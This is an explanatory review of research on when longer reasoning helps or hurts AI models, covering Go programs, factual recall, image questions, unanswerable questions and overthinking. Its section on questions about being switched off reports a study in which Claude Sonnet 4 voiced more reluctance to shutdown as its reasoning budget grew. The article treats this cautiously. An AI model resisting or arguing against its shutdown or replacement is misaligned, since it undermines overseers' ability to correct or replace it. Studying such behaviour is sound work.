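*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, the published version of the study by Ju, Wu and colleagues, also covers an older weakness of Go programs, the *ladder*. In a ladder, one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board, threatening to capture it at every step. The group escapes if it runs into a friendly stone, which may be on the far side of the board. Beginners learn to follow a ladder to its end because nearly every move is forced. According to the earlier paper, ELF OpenGo mishandled ladders even with more search. The mixed network recognized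 80% of ladders in a collection of human games, compared with 59% for the convolutional one.

KataGo's network receives an extra input that marks the stones a ladder can capture, so it doesn't have to learn this from examples. A short program can easily check a ladder because the moves form one forced line. Rings are harder to check this way because the outcome can depend on the eyes and liberties of several groups, and on which liberties they share.

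In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, thanks to the added training examples. He still calls the underlying problem "unsolved". There are so many combinations of groups, eyes and liberties that some ring will always be missing from the training data, and the network may fail on it.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in its 2026 announcement *Transformers are here* that the new networks give much stronger analysis with the same number of playouts and misread complicated fights less often. It gives no results for rings of stones. The new networks are far stronger than the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues built, so that program's losses do not show how the new networks would perform against the attack. Training a new adversary against them and measuring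 its win rate at several search budgets would test this directly.

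## Which mistakes of language models stay the same when they reason for longer?

When a language model writes a longer chain of thought, the same network produces every token, just as a single network evaluates every position in KataGo's search. If the language model's network lacks a fact or has misread an image, the longer chain starts with the same problem. However, some failures that look just as permanent go away once the model has room to reason, and others come from how researchers set up the test.

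### Missing facts

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without a search engine or other tools. One set, SimpleQA, asks for single facts, such as who received an engineering award in 2010. Another, FRAMES, asks questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure. They counted correct answers, abstentions and *hallucinations* (wrong answers), each as a share of all questions.

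Longer reasoning rarely raised accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, and no more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smallest budget had often cut them off before they finished.

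Reasoning for longer mainly changed how willing the models were to answer, and wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Two models gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they abstained more.

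In one example, gpt-oss-20b first suggests that a researcher received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then mentions a CV and an online list of recipients, neither of which it can consult, and ends up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues liken this pattern to confirmation bias. They report that the wrong answer first appears 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% at high effort. If the high-effort chain is eight times as long, the wrong answer appears after about three times as many tokens as at low effort, so the lower percentage doesn't mean the model settles on it sooner.

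The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the plateau. Suppose the wording of a question gives no hint of the answer, as with an obscure person's birthday. Without tools, the model can draw only on the question and its trained network, so its final answer cannot carry more information about the truth than the network holds. A result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate:

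error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

Here m is the number of equally likely answers, and I is the information the network holds about the right one, in bits. A birthday has 365 possible answers, and log₂ 365 is about 8.5. If the network holds no information about it, the error rate is at least 88%, however long the model reasons. (The bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time.)

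A little reasoning helps a model recall what it knows. GPT-5 answered 20% of the SimpleQA questions correctly with almost no reasoning and 41% at low reasoning effort. Zhao and colleagues call a question *compute-limited* if the model has the information but hasn't fully used it, and *information-limited* if the information in the model is missing or too weak.

In one test, GPT-5 mini tried to answer 200 hard research questions with and without a search tool. With the tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without it, accuracy stayed the same even when the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and the share of wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage points.

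### Misread images

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*) trained a model to answer questions about images. They sorted 8,230 of its responses by outcome and used GPT-5.5 to label the errors. The table shows the main groups.

| Outcome | Responses | Mean length in tokens | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, perception tests | 2,370 | 201 | 198 |
| Correct, reasoning tests | 2,203 | 360 | 260 |
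| Misread image | 1,758 | 242 | 216 |
| Missing knowledge | 517 | 430 | 281 |
| Faulty reasoning | 724 | 506 | 305 |

When the model misread an image, it usually did so near the start of a chain of ordinary length. Reasoning failures usually came late, in longer chains. The paper describes knowledge failures as also coming early, in chains of ordinary length, but the mean length of those chains is 55% above the mean for all correct answers. It is 19% above the mean for correct answers on the reasoning tests alone, which may be the fairer comparison if most of the knowledge questions came from those tests.

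The length of a failed chain doesn't show whether a longer one would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues got more direct evidence from a side experiment in which they trained the model for longer and stopped filtering out easy examples. Its chains shrank to a fixed template of about ten tokens. Accuracy on the perception tests fell only from 71.2% to 68.6%, while accuracy on the reasoning tests fell from 56.5% to 44.3%. The extra training may have changed the model in other ways, but most of its skill at reading images evidently did not depend on a long chain.

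An early misreading can make a model's answer wrong even when every later step is valid. *Lost in Perception* (2026) describes how this happens with diagrams in physics and geometry. The model misidentifies part of the diagram, applies a principle that would be appropriate if its reading were correct, and calculates a wrong value. Rechecking the arithmetic won't expose the mistake, because the arithmetic may be correct. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model went back to the image partway through and still kept its first misreading.

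Different models often fail on images for the same reason. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models on visual tasks and attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest involved inferring something the image does not show directly. On tasks where at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models shared the same cause of failure. They may have given different wrong answers, but a second model is a weak check on the first if both miss the same detail.

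Some errors on image questions come from reasoning. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that often perceived images adequately but misunderstood the task. When asked whether a circle moves to the right over several frames, the model relied on a right-pointing arrow inside the circle and never compared the circle's positions. More reasoning could in principle correct this, because the model only had to make the comparison it skipped.

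### Questions that have no answer as posed

Suppose a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a language model for the dose without stating the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight or points out that it is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises and mathematics problems stripped of necessary details, and measured how often models abstained when they should.

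Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. To isolate the effect of length, researchers capped the reasoning of one of them, s1.1, at budgets from 512 to 4,096 tokens. A larger budget made it more accurate on answerable problems, but did not improve its abstention rate on unanswerable versions of grade-school mathematics problems and worsened it on another set of word problems. The second reasoning model showed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

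The reasoning chains often expressed uncertainty even when the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, more reasoning helps little, because the model answers even after detecting that a problem is unsolvable.

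Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards reduce abstention by favouring definite answers. They tested versions of one model family, Tülu 3, saved after successive stages of training. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded the model for answers a program could check. Instructions on when to abstain raised the rate again, without extra reasoning. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The program that judged whether a response was an abstention was right 88% of the time in a manual check, so small differences between reasoning budgets may not be meaningful.

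### Plausible derivations that lead nowhere

A model may be unable to solve a problem that has an answer. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing When to Quit* with Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. After several attempts, it gave an expression that equals 0.6 and said it equalled 0.3. The researchers call such attempts *futile reasoning*.

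Five models were tested on puzzles with three to eight numbers. They almost never reported failure unless the prompt encouraged them to. Plausible derivations with a hidden error made up 57% to 68% of the futile attempts, depending on difficulty. In another 30% to 40%, the model kept proposing new combinations without recognizing that it was making no progress. Failures became harder to spot as the puzzles got harder, because obvious repetition fell from 13% on the easiest puzzles to 2% on the hardest.

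Guan and colleagues varied the difficulty of the puzzles but not the budget for each one. Their percentages therefore describe how the models failed, and some models that were still trying combinations might have found a solution with more time.

The usual training reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a model never gains by refusing. Guan and colleagues instead gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is 2p − 1, which is better than refusing only when p is above one half. They also rewrote failed attempts to end in a refusal and trained the model on those.

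After this training, the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 78.6% to 1.0% for Qwen3-14B. The models solved about as many puzzles as before, so the training mostly replaced wrong answers with refusals.

### How early a failure shows

If a model settles on a wrong approach early, much of its later reasoning may only elaborate that approach. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the probabilities a model assigns to its next token. The model is uncertain when several tokens are about equally likely. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict wrong final answers from this uncertainty, using either the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of a chain of reasoning or the whole chain.

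They compared 23 pairings of a model with a test set or with one difficulty level of it. In 14 of them, an early part of the chain predicted failure better than the whole chain did. The researchers call this *committed failure*. In the other nine, which they call *persistent uncertainty*, the whole chain was generally the better guide. (That term refers to uncertainty building up within one chain, which is different from an error that persists as the budget grows.)

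The evidence for early commitment is weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early part's average advantage was 0.013, and in most of the 14 pairings it was too small to rule out chance. The researchers tried several lengths and kept the best one, which tends to exaggerate the advantage. They also counted a pairing as committed only if the early part had the advantage, so finding that advantage in all 14 is not independent evidence for the idea.

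The study shows when a failure becomes predictable, but it does not test whether more reasoning would have corrected it. If a model repeatedly commits to the same wrong path early in its reasoning, more samples will tend to repeat the mistake.

### When room to reason was all that was missing

A model may know when the telephone was invented and when the Wright brothers first flew, and still be wrong about which came first. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) separated this kind of failure from missing knowledge. They counted a wrong answer to the combined question as a composition failure only after checking that the model knew each fact under several phrasings and could answer each component question.

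Adding facts to a question made it much harder for Qwen3-8B when the model was limited to a few sentences of reasoning, but not when it could use up to 16,000 tokens. With the shorter limit, it failed on 57% of the questions that combined four facts and 92% of those that combined eight, which looks like an inability to combine facts. With the longer limit, it failed on 29% of the questions with four facts, 19% with six and 23% with eight.

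In these small samples, the longer reasoning corrected 13 of 18 failures with four facts, 7 of 10 with six, and 3 of 4 with eight. It helped much more on some tasks than on others. The failure rate fell to 4% when the model had to put events in order, but was still 53% when it had to pick out which events came after a given one. Some of the remaining errors may not be real, since Yu and colleagues judged that 28% of the 251 failures they examined across several models were problems with format or scoring.

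The prompt gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all the facts it needed to solve puzzles about invented people and places. When the model answered every component question correctly, it still got the combined question wrong most of the time.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reported an apparent hard limit on reasoning models. It used four puzzles of adjustable size, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involve swapping checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying people across a river under restrictions on who may be together.

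Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero, and drawing more samples did not help. The reasoning models wrote longer chains as the puzzles grew, then shorter ones near the size at which their accuracy reached zero, although they had most of their 64,000-token allowance left. They still failed when given an explicit algorithm. The researchers concluded that reasoning effort has a scaling limit.

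Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. The clearest fault is that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so the models scored zero whatever they answered. This invalidates those items but does not affect the other puzzles.

Lawsen also argued that the models hit output limits. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 discs takes some 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But 12 discs need only about 41,000, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine discs. He attributes this to models stopping early to avoid a long answer, and one replication did record outputs in which models gave that reason. This explanation fits the shorter reasoning chains near the collapse, but it doesn't prove that the models could have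 finished.

The collapse may also come from small errors that accumulate. If each token has an independent 99.99% chance of being right and the model never corrects itself, it solves the puzzle with 8 discs 77% of the time, with 10 discs 36% of the time and with 12 discs less than 2% of the time. Success falls because each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves, even though accuracy per token stays the same.

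Finally, Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Shojaee and colleagues had tested, and newer models including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 wrote correct programs for 15 discs with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran few trials, and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have memorized the solution. Still, on this puzzle the failure to list every move did not come from ignorance of the method. The models Shojaee and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before, so the puzzle sizes at which their accuracy collapsed are weak evidence about the limits of current models.

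### Telling a plateau from a small budget

An accuracy score counts both wrong and unfinished answers as errors. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) recorded how each response ended. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 responses to mathematics problems by Qwen models and 5 of 300 by DeepSeek ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. When Yang and Hou raised DeepSeek's limit to 8,192 tokens, all five finished, and the automatic scorer marked three of them correct.

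Raising a model's token limit does not necessarily make it reason for longer. On a set of science questions, the Qwen models finished every answer within 2,048 tokens, so their almost identical accuracy with a limit of 8,192 doesn't show what longer reasoning would have done. A test for a plateau has to measure the tokens a model actually writes. The level accuracy of o4-mini on factual questions is good evidence of a plateau, because its chains of reasoning grew more than eightfold.

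A faulty scorer, like a wrong answer key, can make a model seem to stop improving with longer reasoning when it hasn't. Yang and Hou identified 164 mathematics answers that the automatic scorer might have wrongly rejected. Three AI judges unanimously accepted 118 of them.

*A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on puzzles about the order of events. On the hardest puzzles, advanced models failed mainly because their valid chains of reasoning outgrew the *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. Smaller models often got stuck repeating themselves. A larger window might let the advanced models finish, but a model stuck in a loop would probably fill it with more repetition.

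### What tools can fix

Retrieval, which lets a model look up documents while it works, can supply missing facts. Running code helps with long mechanical calculations, since a short program can print thousands of moves without error. Neither can supply the dog's weight in the earlier example, which only the owner knows, so the model has to ask.

Tools that crop or enlarge an image can help with small details. But Chen and colleagues caution that looking again won't recover evidence that the model's vision component is too weak to detect. They recommend improving that component instead of relying on more elaborate reasoning.

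A model can retrieve the right document and still give a wrong answer from memory. *Mr.LHDR* (2026) examined 2,550 runs by research agents and other models on long tasks involving text and images. Among dedicated research systems and models with tools, the most common failure was to override the evidence with prior knowledge. The study measured each failure type's share of the total, so it doesn't show how often retrieval fails overall.

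## When does longer reasoning make answers worse?

A language model sometimes answers a question correctly after a few lines of reasoning and incorrectly after several pages. Researchers call this *overthinking*, though many also use the word for reasoning that is longer than necessary. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), an early study of models like o1, treated overthinking mainly as a waste of computation. Later work found that it can also reduce accuracy. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer and then falls.

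In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed questions to make accuracy fall as models reasoned for longer. They tested nine models, all from 2025: three Claude models, three from OpenAI's o-series and three open models. They needed new questions because longer reasoning did little harm on existing ones. Accuracy hardly changed on four sets of school arithmetic problems, one of which was padded with irrelevant details.

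### How the researchers varied the length

In the *controlled* set-up, the researchers specified a budget in the prompt, such as 4,096 tokens, and told the model to use all of it. For the o-series models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. Models wrote more with larger budgets, though not in proportion. The researchers averaged the accuracy of all responses with the same budget.

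In the *natural* set-up, the prompt does not mention a budget. The model answers each question five times, and the researchers rank the five responses by length. They then compare accuracy at each rank across all questions, from the shortest responses to the longest.

A third set-up names a budget but tells the model that it need not use it all.

### Counting fruit

In one question, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, and that a friend's riddle gives a 61% chance that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. It is then asked how many fruits there are. The answer to every question of this type is two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of them right without reasoning, but only 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1 did much worse in the natural set-up. When the question included five distracting statements, about 70% of its shortest responses were right, compared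 with about 30% of its longest.

In their reasoning, the models tried to use every number in the prompt. They often considered the simple answer partway through and then went back to the riddle. Snippets of Python code had a similar effect on Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on the Python version but remained less accurate than Claude Opus 4 was after its decline. Remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by two points at most, so the distraction had to look relevant to a calculation.

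The o-series models had more trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One such question describes a room of n people in which two probably share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. Models recognized the birthday paradox and started applying its mathematics. In the controlled set-up, o3 was more accurate when the question contained more distracting statements, apparently because the extra statements made the paradox harder to recognize.

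### Predicting grades and solving logic puzzles

The second task uses real data. The model reads a student's hours of study and sleep, stress level and other habits, then predicts the student's grade from 0 to 10. Study hours predict the grade best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate.

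When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model made better predictions, and o3-mini was the only one that longer reasoning still made worse. The models looked for the most similar students and used their grades as a guide. Without those examples, a model could produce a plausible explanation based on sleep but had no data to check it against.

The third task is a set of 200 logic puzzles in which the model uses clues to work out, for example, which position the designer occupies. Filling the largest grids, which are 8 by 8, takes about 6,400 tokens at roughly 100 tokens per deduction, well below the limit of 16,000. In the natural set-up, the model worked through the clues in order in its shortest responses, while its longest responses often contained one trial arrangement after another and doubts about earlier deductions.

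The table shows what happened to accuracy as reasoning got longer.

| Task | Prompt sets the length | Length varies by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with mathematical distractions | Claude models fall; o4-mini, Qwen3 and QwQ rise; o3 and o3-mini stay near perfect; DeepSeek R1 shows no clear trend | Claude models, o4-mini and all three open models fall; o3 and o3-mini stay near perfect |
| Counting, with Python code | Claude models and Qwen3 fall; o-series models rise; QwQ and DeepSeek R1 stay level | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 fall; most others change little |
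| Grades, without examples | Claude models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 fall; Qwen3 rises; the rest change little or show no clear trend | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini fall; most others show no clear trend |
| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini rise; the rest show no clear trend | All nine models fall |

Gema and colleagues list five failure modes of longer reasoning. Claude models get distracted, o-series models apply memorized solutions to questions that look familiar, several models start to rely on misleading features, and all the models lose focus in long deductions. The fifth failure concerns what a model writes about itself.

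### Questions about being switched off

The researchers also used 15 sets of questions about AI risk from an earlier study. One set has 953 questions about survival. In one question, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, and the model must say whether it is okay with that.

Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its responses with little or no reasoning, and in 47% with the largest reasoning budget. Without reasoning, it tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it often wrote that it wanted to keep helping people, and in one response it described "a deep reluctance" about losing the chance. The acceptance rate rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at 71% to 72% for DeepSeek R1.

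A drop of 13 points on 953 questions is too large to be chance. But the researchers chose this set for closer analysis because its trends were clear, and results on most of the other sets were flat or irregular. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that consistently expressed more desire to continue as its reasoning budget grew.

These results show that Claude Sonnet 4's answers depended on its reasoning budget, so figures from its short answers would be wrong for its long ones. They don't show that the model has a wish to survive, because the question is about its feelings and the prompt requires it to fill thousands of tokens, which encourages elaborate introspection. Its responses often included doubts about whether the preference was real or simulated. The answers also don't show what the model would do, because the test gave it no way to resist being switched off.

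### Does the length cause the errors?

A model that gets confused may both write more and make more mistakes. Long responses would then be worse than short ones even if the length didn't cause the mistakes.

Suppose a model gets confused on one attempt in five. Its confused attempts are always longer than the others and are right 30% of the time, while the others are right 90% of the time. Among five attempts at a question, the longest is a confused one about two times in three. The shortest attempt is therefore right about 90% of the time and the longest about 50%, even though length had no effect on whether any attempt was right.

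This objection applies to the natural set-up. Comparing responses to the same question rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but the model may still have been confused on a particular attempt. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% appears only in this set-up.

The controlled set-up avoids this objection because every question gets every budget, and a response counts toward the budget the researchers assigned, whatever its length. But the prompt itself may cause errors, since telling a model to use thousands of tokens suggests that the question is harder than it looks. When the budget was optional, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 still became less accurate on the counting questions with several distractions, so that instruction can't be the whole explanation. Their drop in accuracy in all three set-ups is the study's strongest evidence that longer reasoning causes errors.

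The evidence from the logic puzzles is much weaker. All nine models did worse in their longer responses when length varied naturally, but four did better when the prompt asked for more reasoning. The simplest explanation is that models write more when they are having trouble with a puzzle. Gema and colleagues suggest instead that models manage their reasoning badly when nobody sets a budget. Neither explanation easily accounts for why o3-mini and o4-mini lost accuracy on the puzzles when the budget was optional.

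*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared responses of different lengths to the same question. On questions the model could sometimes solve, accuracy was highest for responses near or slightly below the average length of a correct one, and lower for much shorter or longer ones. Length made little difference on questions the model nearly always or hardly ever solved. The model's confusion could produce this pattern too.

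A long wrong answer may come from too little thought about each idea. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites researchers who found that incorrect responses to hard problems used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. They called this *underthinking* because the models dropped promising approaches too early.

*BiasTrace* (2026) tried to separate the effect of overthinking from that of length in biased outputs from Qwen3 models. Reasoning labelled as excessive deliberation averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the rest. After adjustment for length, the odds of a biased output were still about 2.5 times as high for the labelled reasoning. Length also independently predicted bias. How a model uses the extra tokens therefore seems to matter as well as how many it writes, although a statistical adjustment cannot establish the cause.

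### Abandoning a correct answer

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled length more directly. They gave two open models budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, they added "Wait" so it would continue, and when it reached the budget, they made it answer.

On 60 AIME problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 28.2% right with 500 tokens of reasoning, 53.8% with 8,000 and 55.8% with 12,000, but fell to 54.9% with 16,000. Another model, s1-32B, fell from 47.6% to 45.8% between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the DeepSeek model peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000. The gains from early reasoning were far larger than the later losses. On another set of mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens for the easiest levels and 8,000 for the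 hardest.

Zhou and colleagues also counted how often an answer changed from right to wrong. From 12,000 tokens onward, they report 79 such changes and only 24 in the other direction. The 60 problems can't have produced that net loss of 55 right answers, because only about 33 answers were right at 12,000 tokens and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. We therefore can't use the counts to judge how common the problem is.

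In 54 of 80 cases that were read individually, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. For example, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then raised the possibility that it had counted some twice and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, it tried a second valid method and made a mistake. The remaining 10 mostly involved repetitive, unfocused text.

Whether extra reasoning helps depends on how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Suppose each further step corrects 3% of the wrong answers and spoils 1% of the right ones. Accuracy then moves toward 75%, so longer reasoning helps a model that begins at 28% a lot but hurts one that begins at 99%. This would explain why accuracy peaks early on easy problems, and why a task as easy as counting two fruits shows the harm so well. If the problems still unsolved are the hardest ones,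 corrections also become rarer as reasoning continues, so accuracy can rise at first and fall later.

### Checking the answer at every step

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut each chain of reasoning at every line break, added a sentence that made the model answer immediately, and compared each answer with the answer key. They called a case *harmful overthinking* if an early answer was right and the final one wrong, and *verbose* if the model kept the right answer but went on writing.

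| Model and test | Final answer right | Right at some point | Right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Stopping Qwen3 at its first correct answer would have shortened its average reasoning chain on AIME from about 370 steps to 30. Five models that work with images also lost correct answers, but less often on easy questions. On a set of questions about diagrams, they lost correct answers at rates between 3.9% and 7.8%.

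Some of these early successes must be luck. GPQA questions have four options, and a model that makes five independent guesses will pick the right one at least once 76% of the time. Luck explains much less on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, though the right number may appear in a chain as one of several candidates. Caldarella and colleagues point out that the image models lost correct answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%). Pure guessing should produce the opposite pattern, although the two kinds of question may differ in difficulty.

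Another model classified 4,842 of the image models' lost answers. Most came from faulty logic or from misreading the image on a second look, and calculation errors were not the main cause for any model on any test. One question asked which animal would become less common if gulls disappeared. An image model first gave the correct answer, krill, then changed it to herring, although it explained that herring would increase.

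### Does a wider spread of answers explain it?

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) propose that longer reasoning mainly makes a model's answers more varied. They tested three small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. On school arithmetic problems, adding "Wait" lengthened the smallest model's average response from 385 tokens to 1,100, and accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3%. At almost 16,000 tokens, accuracy had fallen to 70.3%.

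Their explanation treats answers as points on a line. The model's answers scatter around a centre with spread s, the reward is highest at the correct answer and falls away over a width r, and the distance between the two centres is d. The average reward is then

1 / √(2π(s² + r²)) × exp(−d² / (2(s² + r²)))

If a model's answers are centered on the wrong place, some scatter helps because a few answers land near the right one. The best amount of scatter, s, depends on the distance d from the center to the right answer and on r, which sets how close an answer must be to earn much reward. The average reward peaks when s² + r² equals d², and more scatter after that mostly produces misses. With d at 2 and r at 0.5, increasing s from 0.5 to 2 raises the average reward nearly twelvefold, but increasing s further to 6 cuts the reward by about half. If the answers are already centered on the right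 place, any extra scatter lowers the average reward.

To test this, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their *entropy*, which is zero when all the answers agree. For the smallest model on school arithmetic, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from 385 to about 6,100 tokens. Accuracy fell as the variation in answers became large.

They also call the early gains an illusion produced by the same scatter. That is hard to believe for difficult mathematics. Guessing at random among a thousand possible AIME answers would be right about once in a thousand tries, while the DeepSeek model in Zhou and colleagues' experiment nearly doubled its accuracy as its budget grew. The method may also have contributed to the later decline. The word "Wait" implies that something is wrong, and these models had to keep reasoning for about forty times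 as long as they normally would on an arithmetic problem.

### Tasks where thinking also harms people

People sometimes do worse when they put their reasoning into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used this to predict where reasoning would make language models do worse. They picked six tasks from psychology on which deliberation hurts people's performance, and expected it to hurt models' performance only where models share the limitation responsible. They tested models from 2024, mostly by comparing answers with and without a chain of thought, which measures the effect of reasoning at all rather than of reasoning for longer.

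Reasoning was harmful on three of the tasks:

- **Artificial grammar.** The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and judges whether a new string fits. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first. People also do worse at this when they look for rules they can state.
- **Faces.** The model picks out a person from five faces that share the same description, such as hair colour and age group. GPT-4o fell from 64% to 51.2% and Claude 3 Opus from 44% to 29.6%. Words are a poor way to record the small differences that distinguish one face from another.
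- **Rules with exceptions.** The model learns which of two groups each of ten vehicles belongs to. One feature predicts the group 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identifies it every time. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list without reasoning and 12.5 with it, because it kept returning to the rule that almost worked.

Reasoning did not hurt every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the grammar task with reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance. The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, is from GPT-4o answering directly to OpenAI's o1-preview. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

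Reasoning had mixed effects on the other three tasks. People get worse at spotting a contradiction after they try to explain how both statements could be true, but GPT-4o improved from about 53% to 94% with reasoning on one set of such problems. Without reasoning, it scored close to chance, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen. Reasoning made no clear difference on a task about tilting glasses of water, where people do better by imagining the movement. Choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features overloads human memory, but models can reread the list, and both Claude models chose better with reasoning.

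### Newer models

Studies from 2026 still find harm from longer reasoning. *BrainBench* (2026), a common-sense test of models including Claude Opus 4.6, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means. It hurt on some questions about simple physics and on trick questions about wording, where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long deliberation was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe or intend, and that limiting thinking tokens reduced the problem. A model's confusion could cause both long deliberation and failure, but confusion alone cannot easily explain why the limit helped.

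In October 2026, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* measured six models on four groups of tests. Their accuracy at the end of the reasoning was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak during the reasoning, and 41% to 74% of the reasoning was surplus by the study's measure. Most late steps changed nothing, but those that changed something were harmful more often than early ones. The loss is somewhat exaggerated because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements.

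It is not yet known whether Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 do worse with longer reasoning on the questions that Gema and colleagues wrote. Anthropic advises that the highest effort level often adds little for Claude Fable 5.2, which describes a plateau rather than a decline. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a result that the best reasoning length shrinks as models become more capable, so a length that suited last year's model could be too long for this year's.

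### Can a model learn when to stop?

Stopping rules work well for saving computation. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* reports that training a model on its own shorter solutions reduced waste without lowering performance. Zhou and colleagues stopped the reasoning at warning signs such as hesitation, falling confidence and frequent changes of answer. Their rule kept 97% of the peak accuracy with 60% of the computation, so it saved computation without improving the answers.

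Caldarella and colleagues tested whether stopping early also prevents the loss of correct answers. Their rule ended the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps.

| Rule | Accuracy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5% | 17.2 |
| Stop after 5 unchanged answers | 64.3% | 8.9 |
| Stop after 2 unchanged answers | 63.2% | 5.1 |

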